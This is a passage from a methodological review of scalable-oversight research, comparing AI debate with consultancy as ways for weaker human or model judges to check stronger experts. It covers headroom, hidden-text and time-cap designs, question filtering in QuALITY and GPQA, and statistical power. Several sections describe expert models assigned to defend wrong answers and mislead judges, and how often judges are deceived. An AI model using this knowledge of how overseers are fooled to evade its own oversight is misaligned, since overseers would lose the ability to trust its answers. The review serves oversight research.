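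An experimenter can look for these stretches by piloting a task with several judges of very different ability. If they all score alike, the task probably falls on a flat stretch for all of them, and the level of the scores shows which one. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks on which judges improve steeply with ability and their opponents do not. That is sensible for building an oversight system, but choosing test tasks this way selects the cases in which oversight is most likely to succeed.

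### Whether the expert's advantage is usable

Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks between the two flat stretches and found that most single-turn benchmarks were either saturated or noisily labelled. They chose 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and produces the missing grid.

Noisy labels are particularly damaging in debate experiments. In the researchers' earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced much of that apparent failure to faults in the tasks and tests. A review done largely by language models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and some of the tests rejected solutions that met the specification.

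The new experiments used five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Each model's solo rate below is the share of problems it solved from scratch. Gains are measured against open consultancy, in macro-F1 points.

| Task | Debater (solo rate) | Judge (solo rate) | Gain from debate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
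| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |

The judge that could solve the most programming problems gained 14 points, while the judge that could solve the fewest gained nothing, so a weak judge does not necessarily benefit from help.

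The researchers argue that debate helps when the critic provides a "usable advantage", which has two parts. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. This was true of the three pairings that gained. In the other two, the critic's lead was 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B and slightly negative for gpt-oss. A more obvious measure is how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was positive for all five pairings, so it didn't distinguish the ones that gained.

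Second, the judge must treat the critic's verdict as a claim to check. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked anything out for itself. The three judges that gained showed such signs in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge showed them in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one, while Qwen3-4B fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Each rate has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, so the larger drops are unlikely to be noise.

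I find the first part better supported than the second.

 

A judge that blindly copied a better critic would also improve, and in the three successful pairings the judges ended within 3 points of the critic's own score. Copying an equally good critic would change little, which is enough to explain the two null results. Checking should matter more when a critic tries to mislead, but these critics were free to say what they believed. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate them.

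There were also only five pairings, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered several measures. They call the condition a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments, but warn that they cannot cleanly separate the critic's lead from broader differences in capability, since the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems.

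The null results are fairly precise. The minimum detectable effects given earlier come from standard errors of about 1.2 points for gpt-oss and 1.7 for Qwen3-4B. With the data collected, the confidence intervals are a better guide to how large a gain is still possible, and they include gains of up to 3.7 points for gpt-oss and 3.1 for Qwen3-4B.

The size of the largest programming gain is uncertain because about half of it depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the expert's defence and construct its own check, which handicapped it in consultancy, the comparison condition. When the researchers removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score rose from 69 to 77, its debate score barely moved, and the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The researchers treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate.

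### People and models with the same questions

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges and weaker AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One statement in each pair was true. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each human participant chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again.

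Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two changes differ by 18.8 points, but the consultancy group started 10 points higher, so the final accuracies differ by only 8.9 points. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24, so final accuracy alone does not establish that debate beats consultancy.

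To see how much the unequal start contributed, it helps to count the people who changed their minds. If U is the starting accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the protocol corrects and l the share of right answers that it loses, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − U) × c − U × l

High starting accuracy reduces the measured gain in two ways, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. The debate group corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers and changed 4 of 38 right answers to wrong ones. The consultancy group corrected 16 of 39 and lost 18 of 41. If the consultancy group had changed its answers at the debate group's rates, it would have finished at 63.0% accuracy instead of 48.8%. If the debate group had changed its answers at the consultancy group's rates, it would have finished at 47.3% instead of 57.6%. Debate's advantage would be about 10 to 14 points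 from an equal start, so the unequal start explains between a quarter and a half of the 18.8-point difference in gains.

This calculation assumes that the rates would be the same for a group with a different starting accuracy. It also shows that debate's advantage came from losing fewer right answers, 11% compared with 44% for consultancy. Consultancy corrected errors at least as often as debate did.

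Two further groups read debates and answered individually before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105. When all three groups are pooled (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16. That is good evidence that accuracy improves after a debate, though by less than the headline 16 points. The comparison with consultancy remains weak because it uses a single group of 80. Also, no group answered twice without any help.

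Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost equal headroom but again different results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), correcting 13 of its 30 errors and losing 2 of 168 right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068), correcting 5 of 28 errors and losing 17 of 162 right answers. Gemini 3 Flash shows the ceiling effect more clearly. It started at 92.9%, corrected 6 of its 14 errors and lost no right answers, but the improvement was not significant after statistical correction.

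Three small open models had more room to improve but did worse, and they could not reliably use whatever the debaters knew. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and its answers depended heavily on which argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true statement's defender opened the debate and 27.3% when the false statement's defender did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% and 42.4% in the same two conditions.

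Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger model judges gained little because their training data probably already contained the relevant facts. This explanation fits the idea of a usable advantage, but they did not report the debaters' own accuracy, so readers cannot check how much more the debaters knew than each judge.

### Judges who start below chance

A judge who knows nothing about a two-option question guesses and scores about 50%, but a judge with a false belief can do much worse. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and choose the false one that the government funded research and concluded such flights were not viable.

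Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share k of the questions, holds a false belief about a share m, and guesses the rest. Accuracy is then ½ + (k − m)/2. At 20% accuracy, m exceeds k by 60 percentage points. A score of 50% could come from pure guessing or from equal numbers of true and false beliefs. These cases call for different kinds of help, because a judge who is guessing needs information, whereas one with a false belief must first give up an answer that seems right.

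A gain is ambiguous if it raises judges' accuracy only to 50% or less. A protocol that confused misled judges until they guessed at random would raise their accuracy from 20% to 50% without teaching them anything. The same confusion would lower well-informed judges' accuracy towards 50%, so an experimenter can detect it by reporting the two groups separately.

This comparison is possible because Carro and colleagues asked participants about each general topic before showing them the specific statements. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar comparison with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued about the truth of specific claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

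| Judges | Protocol | Before | After | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, true general belief | Debate | 61.7% | 70.2% | 33% | 7% |
| | Consultancy | 60.4% | 58.3% | 53% | 38% |
| Carro and colleagues, false general belief | Debate | 20.0% | 44.4% | 36% | 22% |
| | Consultancy | 37.5% | 34.4% | 30% | 58% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
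| | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42% | 36% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

In the first study, the 45 people with false general beliefs who read a debate started below chance. Their accuracy more than doubled but remained below 50%. The better-informed group improved as well, so confusion alone cannot explain the result, but neither group's change was significant after correction. Most of the 10-point difference in starting accuracy between debate and consultancy came from participants with false general beliefs, who started at 20.0% in debate and 37.5% in consultancy.

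The sceptics in the COVID-19 study started at 59% to 62% accuracy, well above chance and only a few points behind the mainstream group. A false general belief need not lead to wrong answers on specific claims. For example, a mask sceptic may easily accept the true claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, which someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject. The study shows that debate can help people who hold disputed views, but it does not test judges who are mostly wrong at the start. Experimenters who want such judges have to measure their accuracy on the specific questions used.

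Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both COVID-19 groups, mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for mainstream judges (15 points, against 5 for sceptics), but they are comparing final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. The gap is large for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Each person judged many claims, and when the researchers allowed for this, the evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the groups was weak (p = 0.13).

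Their results by confidence come closer to separating ignorance from false belief. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, 50.0% of those given with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those given with high confidence. Flipping a coin would have corrected half, so judges who had been confidently wrong did worse than chance, even though one debater had argued for the right answer.

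Instructions can make models start far below chance, but the results are hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues created headroom by telling model judges to adopt a false general belief, which lowered starting accuracy to between 4% and 18% for the five proprietary models and between 11% and 45% for the three small open models. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt asked the models to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a change in score may reflect how a model balanced those two instructions.

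## Ways of making the judge know less than the expert

Experimenters can rarely find a judge and an expert who already differ by the right amount, so they create the difference. They hide the text a question is about, limit the time for reading it, recruit judges who don't know the subject, or use a weaker model as the judge. Hiding the text creates an information asymmetry, where the expert has material the judge cannot see. Using an untrained person or a weaker model creates a capability gap, a difference in knowledge or reasoning skill that remains even when the judge sees everything the expert sees. A time limit creates some of both, because the judge can open the text but cannot take in all of it.

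*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines capability asymmetry through unassisted accuracy, on the assumption that accuracy rises with capability. Each participant answers the same question alone. The judge must be less capable than the better of two consultants or, in a stricter version, than both. An experimenter can check this before running any debates. But two judges can both score 55%, one because they lack a document and the other because they lack skill. They have the same headroom, but different kinds of help would raise their scores.

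### Hiding the text

The 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a dataset about long texts, and kept only those about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Nineteen people served as judges and debaters, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Only the experts could read the story. In each turn of a debate, an expert could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the words were really in the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

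Fiction keeps unassisted accuracy low because general knowledge does not reveal what an invented character did. Judges began most debates close to even odds, with 97% of their starting probabilities between 35% and 65%. However, a judge who reports even odds may still guess better than chance. Khan and colleagues later showed people only the questions and answers from the same dataset, and these people chose correctly 60% of the time.

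Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Going by the percentages in their error analysis, judges were wrong in 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The result is fragile, because one more mistake in debate would have raised p to about 0.06. A true difference of 10 points would reach significance in only about half of studies this size. They also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. They ran partial checks for this, but the test treats every session as independent.

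The estimate of the upper bound comes from debaters, who rated after each session how correct the official answer was, from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). About 10% of answers got a 3 (ambiguous or arguable), 1% got a 2 and 2% got a 1. If a perfect judge gets half the ambiguous questions right and misses all those rated 1 or 2, the best possible accuracy is 100 − 5 − 3 = 92%. The published estimate is about 92.5%, which matches this calculation if the questions rated 2 also count as half right. Khan and colleagues report the same number, but they got it by measuring the accuracy of a language model that could read the story.

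The true bound may be higher because, as Michael and colleagues point out, a debater can often guess which answer the question writer intended while disagreeing with it. Their error analysis also suggests a higher bound. If 7.5% of judgments were inevitably wrong, about 12 of the 154 debates should have failed for that reason, but at most six of the 24 errors have a label that indicates a problem with the question, such as a false premise or an answer that the text only implies. Six failures would put the bound at about 96% and leave 12 points of headroom above debate instead of 8.5.

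They also ran both protocols with GPT-4 as the expert and humans as judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, and they found no difference. The standard error of that comparison is 6.4 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Judges in the consultancies were already within 12.5 points of the estimated upper bound, and even if debate had raised accuracy to that bound, the result would have been significant only about two times in three. The 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from −14.5 to +10.5 points, which includes both zero and the 10-point advantage found with human experts.

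The consultancy score was high partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

When the judge cannot see the story, an expert helps most by finding the decisive passage and quoting it. GPT-4 did this badly. It used 127 of the 500 characters of quotation that the two sides could share in each round of debate, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. Debaters had to choose the right passages, but they didn't need to show much of the story. The average human debate revealed only 3.5% of it.

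Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by giving a model judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Arguments made it easier for the expert on the wrong side to mislead the judge. Human judges also seem to have relied mostly on quotations, as 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they did. When these judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the expert on the right side had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of those debates.

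When the judge can't see the text, the design rewards experts for finding useful passages at least as much as for arguing well. It also depends on a tool that verifies that quotations come from the text. Khan and colleagues note that without one, an expert defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

Their own main experiment also hid the stories from judges but used models as experts throughout. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% alone, but on different sets of questions. For consultancy and debate, the researchers collected 953 judgments on 47 questions. They measured the unassisted score three weeks after that test began, with 480 judgments on 24 questions. Judges tend to be misled by the same wrong answers, so the 20 or so judgments on each question are far from independent. If 30% of the variance were between questions,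 the standard error of the 60% would be nearly 6 points, rather than the 2 points that 480 independent judgments would give. An error of that size cannot explain a 28-point gain, but it makes any estimate of the share of the gap recovered much less certain.

A debate score of 88% also left little room to rank better protocols. Letting the judge question the debaters gave the same accuracy as a fixed transcript. In the pilot batches, the researchers changed the debater model, the prompts, the length of arguments and the method for selecting persuasive ones, and accuracy with fixed transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. Perhaps none of these changes matters much, but small gains would also have been hard to detect. If the 953 judgments divided about equally among the four versions of the protocols, the smallest detectable gain over 88% was about 7 points, even treating every judgment as independent.

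When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judges' answers to each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate rose to between 95% and 98%. The answer key therefore allows scores well above the 89% they had borrowed as a reference for informed readers. A protocol could still have improved on debate by 7 to 10 points, but the experiment would have reliably detected only gains close to the largest possible.

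### Capping the reading time

Earlier experiments on the same dataset had found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. Hired writers had read the story and, for each of two answers, one right and one wrong, wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations. Clicking a quotation took the judge to its place in the story. The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bowman and colleagues also limited reading time in part of their 2022 trial.

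The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round in which writers attacked each other's arguments. It gave judges five minutes and used only the better-performing half of 32 pilot participants.

| What the judge had | 90 seconds, one round | 5 minutes, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | Not tested |
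| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 81.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 77.7% |

The 90-second figures cover about half the questions, those whose wrong option had passed both of the study's plausibility tests. The five-minute figures leave out the 7% to 8% of cases in which judges abstained. Arguments did not help in either experiment, and the small losses in the second were not significant. These losses disappeared when the researchers changed the incentives so that judges answered only if they were at least 75% sure.

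Lack of headroom does not explain these results. Untimed readers reach 89% on the hard QuALITY questions, about 16 points above the 73% that judges reached with quotations. The released data from the 90-second experiment also cover 1,472 questions, each judged by three workers in each condition, so even a gain of about 3 points would probably have shown up if the judgments were independent. This null result is much more informative than the one Michael and colleagues obtained from 163 sessions with GPT-4.

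The time limit seems to have had less effect than its designers intended. In pilots, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy. In the main task, the median worker finished in 69 seconds with the story alone and in under a minute with help. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and many may have decided that more searching wasn't worth the time. A cap of this kind leaves unassisted accuracy well above chance, at a level that depends on the judge's patience and skill at skimming as well as on the time allowed.

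Letting the judge open the story also changes which help is valuable. The judge then needs to know where to look, and a quotation with a link shows them in seconds. An argument takes time to read and may be false. Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who completed a survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their debates worked when these did not. Their debates had no fixed length, so an expert could always expect another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debate because they could see only the quoted parts of the story.

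Later experiments make debate length a less likely explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut three rounds to one, and in 2026 Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates without measurable loss. But all three used model judges and fixed numbers of rounds, so none tested whether experts behave more honestly when they don't know which round will be the last. Questions from the judge are an even less likely explanation, because they made no difference to the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

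That leaves access to the story as the most plausible explanation, together with a difference in what the studies compared. The comparison group in the 90-second experiment already had quotations chosen for both answers. In the hidden-text experiments, an unassisted judge had no quotations and a consultant supplied them for one side only, so the measured benefit of debate included the benefit of seeing both sides' evidence. If the benefit is measured the same way in the 90-second experiment, quotations and arguments together raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.7%. The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since quotations helped in both designs and adding arguments to them gave no further benefit.

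### Recruiting people without the expertise

Using judges who don't know the subject most closely matches the situation that worries people about future AI. The experimenter doesn't have to hide any information, and the judges' difficulty is real. But the experimenter has less control over unassisted accuracy, because it depends on what the recruits already know.

Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions for this purpose, choosing ten developments that are real but not widely known, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They also arranged for roughly half the judges in each condition to hold a false general belief about the topic. This balance pulls average accuracy towards 50%, so the low starting scores partly reflect the design, not just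 public ignorance.

The experts had no source text to quote from and at most 100 words per turn, so useful help meant an explanation that a lay reader could follow and find believable. The judge could not verify an expert's factual claims, only check whether they fit with the rest of the debate. This makes a persuasive falsehood harder to expose than in a design with certified quotations.

One group of 89 people saw a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim about the same topic, which tested whether this help taught them anything beyond the answer. For example, someone who learned from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners had really flown should also do better on a question about the crash in 2000. These judges scored 58.4%, almost the same as judges who answered on the claim they had seen debated, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes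 chance. Hidden-text experiments rarely include such a test, because knowing one fact about an invented story is of little use for anything else.

The main drawback of using recruits is small sample size. Each person in this experiment judged only one debate or consultancy, which keeps judgments independent but makes each one expensive. A power calculation had set the target at 20 people for each combination of protocol and prior belief, enough to detect a medium-sized effect on a standard statistical scale. That does not make the experiment very sensitive to differences in accuracy. With 92 people in the debate group, the smallest detectable before-and-after gain is about 14 percentage points if a quarter of them switch between right and wrong. The smallest detectable difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups is about 21 points.

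Michael and colleagues identify another difficulty, which grows with the size of the study. A useful judge must not know the answer beforehand and should ideally know little about the subject, but people learn about a subject by judging questions on it. Their unassisted accuracy can therefore rise during data collection, which reduces headroom. Hidden stories avoid this problem because judges start each new story knowing nothing about it.

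### Using a weaker model as the judge

An experimenter can also show a model judge everything the expert sees and control its unassisted accuracy by picking a stronger or weaker model. However, a model weak enough to leave headroom may be too weak to follow the arguments.

Khan and colleagues explain in an appendix why they settled on hidden text. They first had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks with no hidden material. On all but TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the judge did worse than GPT-4 did with the best of several ordinary prompting methods. GPT-4's unassisted accuracy was above 70% on every task they tried, so they suspected that the tasks were too easy for debate to help.

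Khan and colleagues next tried GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. GPT-4 scored below 40%, which left plenty of headroom, but debate seemed not to help there either, because the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. When the judge and the experts are the same model, a question too hard for the judge will usually be too hard for the experts too. Khan and colleagues describe the GPQA result as anecdotal and give no accuracy figures.

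Even when the experts had a real advantage, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging, debate did not raise Claude 2's accuracy on tasks such as MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The researchers guessed that the judge was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with newer models. They also found that models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer on such tasks. Concessions inflate the judge's accuracy without showing that debate can expose a model that keeps defending a wrong answer. They were rarer in debates about long stories, where an expert can usually find a quotation that seems to support the wrong answer.

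Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues systematically compared nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Three tasks had an article that only the experts could read, five had no article, and one combined text with images that everyone could see. They used GPQA both with and without an article explaining the answer, which shows how an experimenter can turn a capability gap into an information asymmetry without changing the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, played the experts, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

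| Judge | Article hidden: debate against judge alone | Text tasks with nothing hidden: debate against judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate even where it had the most room to improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the experts, so its result on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge is weak evidence about overseeing a stronger model. Kenton and colleagues regard the two judges in between as the most relevant and conclude that debate gave them a small benefit or none. Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

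The experiment could have missed modest gains. The five text tasks with nothing hidden provide 640 questions. For a judge who starts near 70%, an unpaired comparison of that size would reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more. The image task has only 128 questions, so the gain would have to be about 14 points. Every protocol used the same questions, so a paired analysis would be somewhat more sensitive. GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it comes from one of four comparisons.

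Headroom may not have been the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate was unfamiliar to these models because developers had trained them to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding made them less accurate or had no significant effect, possibly because they then ignored better reasoning in the debate.

These findings describe models from 2023 and 2024. Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found gains in three of five pairings, on tasks that hid nothing from the judge. In those three pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left the rate at which they rejected correct ones about the same. The critic often helped by giving the judge something to test, such as an input on which a program fails. A failing input serves much the same purpose as a certified quotation,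 except that the judge has to do some work to confirm it.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers also use weaker models to approximate what people would do, an approach called "artificial sandwiching". The weaker model takes the place of the non-expert in Cotra's design, so a run that would take weeks with people takes hours.

Using models as judges allows much larger samples. Khan and colleagues needed four weeks to collect their 953 human test judgments. They could use each story only once with people, which left 200 questions for all their human experiments. They could reuse questions freely with models, and they repeated their comparison on 400. At 76% accuracy, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 47 questions and 2 with 400. The same model can also judge each question under every protocol, a paired design that doesn't work with people because they would remember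 the question.

Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to models, far more than any human study could, but their results are less precise than one would expect from that number. The calls all concern the same 1,152 questions, and repeated answers don't average out the differences between questions. A researcher with a fixed budget would usually do better to add questions than to collect more answers to each one.

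If the judge is a weaker model and the expert simply tries to give the right answer, the judge does best by agreeing, and the experiment measures only deference. Human judges mostly don't raise this problem. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the expert's own choice was correct on 84% of questions in the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge and on 71% in the image task, so a judge that always agreed would have scored the same. The experimenter therefore has to create a conflict. Debate does this by making one expert defend the wrong answer, but other oversight methods need a deliberate source of bad advice.

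The evidence is mixed on whether results from model judges carry over to people. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the protocols ranked in the same order for both kinds of judge. But debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by 10 with people, so a human study planned from the model results would have had far too few participants. People were underconfident after debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. Model judges also rated Claude 2.1 as a clearly more persuasive debater than GPT-3.5, but human judges were about equally accurate with either.

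Carro and colleagues found a sharper difference in 2026, with debate making people more accurate but mostly not helping models. Lack of headroom may partly explain this, because the five stronger models started at 85% to 93% accuracy when they weren't told what to believe. When the researchers assigned them true or false general beliefs, they started at 50% to 54%, much closer to the human judges, but only two of the five then improved significantly. A model assigned a belief is an imperfect substitute for a person who holds it.

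Model judges are most useful for finding faulty prompts, estimating how much questions vary and discarding protocols that plainly fail. Researchers who want to know how much a protocol would help people still need to test it on people.

A judge model may already know the text that is hidden from it. The QuALITY stories used in these studies are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story, which suggests that it could not use any such memory. That result applies to one model from 2023, so experimenters have to measure unassisted accuracy again for every new judge.

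## Selecting questions and participants by difficulty

Some questions about a story are easy even for a judge who can't see it, because common sense or a single quotation is enough to answer them. Researchers who run debates on QuALITY therefore use only part of the dataset, selecting questions by how well earlier readers did on each one.

### The filter behind the hard QuALITY questions

For the *QuALITY* dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), two freelance writers each wrote ten four-option questions about every text. Five workers then read each question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit, answered the questions and rated them. The majority vote set the official answer. Writers earned a bonus for questions that the hurried readers got wrong and the careful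 readers got right. About half of the 6,737 questions in the final dataset count as hard, meaning that most hurried readers got them wrong.

Khan and colleagues used a stricter filter than the dataset's own. They first required every untimed reader to have chosen the official answer, which raises the upper bound and removes many faulty questions. This condition is stricter for questions with more readers. If each reader has an 80% chance of matching the official answer, a question passes 51% of the time with three readers and 33% of the time with five. Michael and colleagues imposed the same condition and took 59% of their questions from the part of the dataset with only three readers per question. Because the official answer is largely those readers' own vote, the condition tests whether readers agree, which doesn't guarantee that they are right.

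Headroom comes from the next condition, that fewer than half of the 45-second readers (at most two of five) answered correctly. This discards questions that people can answer from a glance at the text or from the options alone, but five readers is a small sample, so a question that hurried readers get right 60% of the time still has a 32% chance of passing. The filter also favours questions with a wrong option that attracts people who half know the story, and such questions can push unassisted accuracy below chance. Accuracy stayed above chance for Khan and colleagues' human judges, who scored 60% without the story.

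Two further conditions reduce the risk of errors in the answer key. All untimed readers had to rate the question answerable and unambiguous, whereas the dataset itself requires only a majority to do so. The writer's intended answer also had to match the official answer, and these differ on about 4% of the questions written.

Khan and colleagues also required an average rating of at least 1.5 for the amount of context a question needs, on a scale where 1 means a sentence or two and 2 means a long paragraph or two. This guards against a ceiling in the assisted conditions. If one sentence answers the question, an honest expert will quote it and accuracy will be near the top under every protocol. But the readers barely agreed about context. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the filter probably let through some questions that a single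 quotation could answer and excluded some good ones.

Finally, the researchers kept the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that untimed readers found most tempting. Agreement on which distractor was best was low (alpha = 0.21). Halving the number of options doubles the chance level, but a tempting wrong option stops unassisted accuracy from rising much further. For the human experiments, Khan and colleagues read every remaining question themselves and dropped those that made no sense with two options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer.

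Later studies used 89% as the score of an informed reader, but that figure predates most of this filtering. Pang and colleagues gave questions from 20 texts to three new readers each and scored the majority vote. Their percentages imply that about 160 of these questions were hard, so the figure has a standard error of at least 2.4 points. A single reader would probably do worse than a vote of three, but the stricter filter and the smaller number of options should both make the questions easier for someone who has read the story. I would guess that the gain from easier questions is larger than the loss from using a single reader, but the published figure isn't enough to tell.

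### Questions that only specialists can answer

The hard QuALITY questions are hard only for people without the time or permission to read the passage. GPQA applies the same idea to scientific knowledge. David Rein and colleagues had specialists write the questions and other specialists check them, then tested skilled people from outside the field who had unrestricted web access. According to the tracker labindex, specialists answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards, and non-experts answered 34% correctly. With four options per question, correcting the 65% and 34% for guessing implies that specialists understood 53% of the questions and non-experts 12%.

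GPQA is close to what Cotra's sandwiching setup calls for, because specialists still outperform non-experts who can use a search engine. Its drawbacks are an accuracy ceiling of perhaps 74% and an answer key that specialists often failed to reproduce. Most people therefore use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the subset keeps questions that both specialist validators answered correctly and most non-experts missed.

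Models now have almost no headroom left on GPQA Diamond. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page because it no longer runs the test on new models.

These scores may already be at the upper bound. labindex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions (16) may be invalid, but GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven. Either fewer than 16 answers in the key are wrong, or the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer instead of the correct one, which it could do if it had seen the questions in training.

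This change removes one obstacle to oversight experiments, since Khan and colleagues had found that their debaters knew too little to argue about GPQA. But it also means that a frontier model can no longer serve as the judge, because its unaided accuracy leaves no room for improvement. Human non-experts still could, provided that they work without AI. The 34% was measured when "unrestricted web access" meant something different, and anyone repeating the measurement would now have to exclude chatbots.

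### Removing people who do too well

The choice of participants, like the choice of questions, can leave too little headroom. Bowman and colleagues had this problem in their 2022 trial. One of its two tasks was MMLU, whose exam questions range from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, where participants had five minutes per question for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

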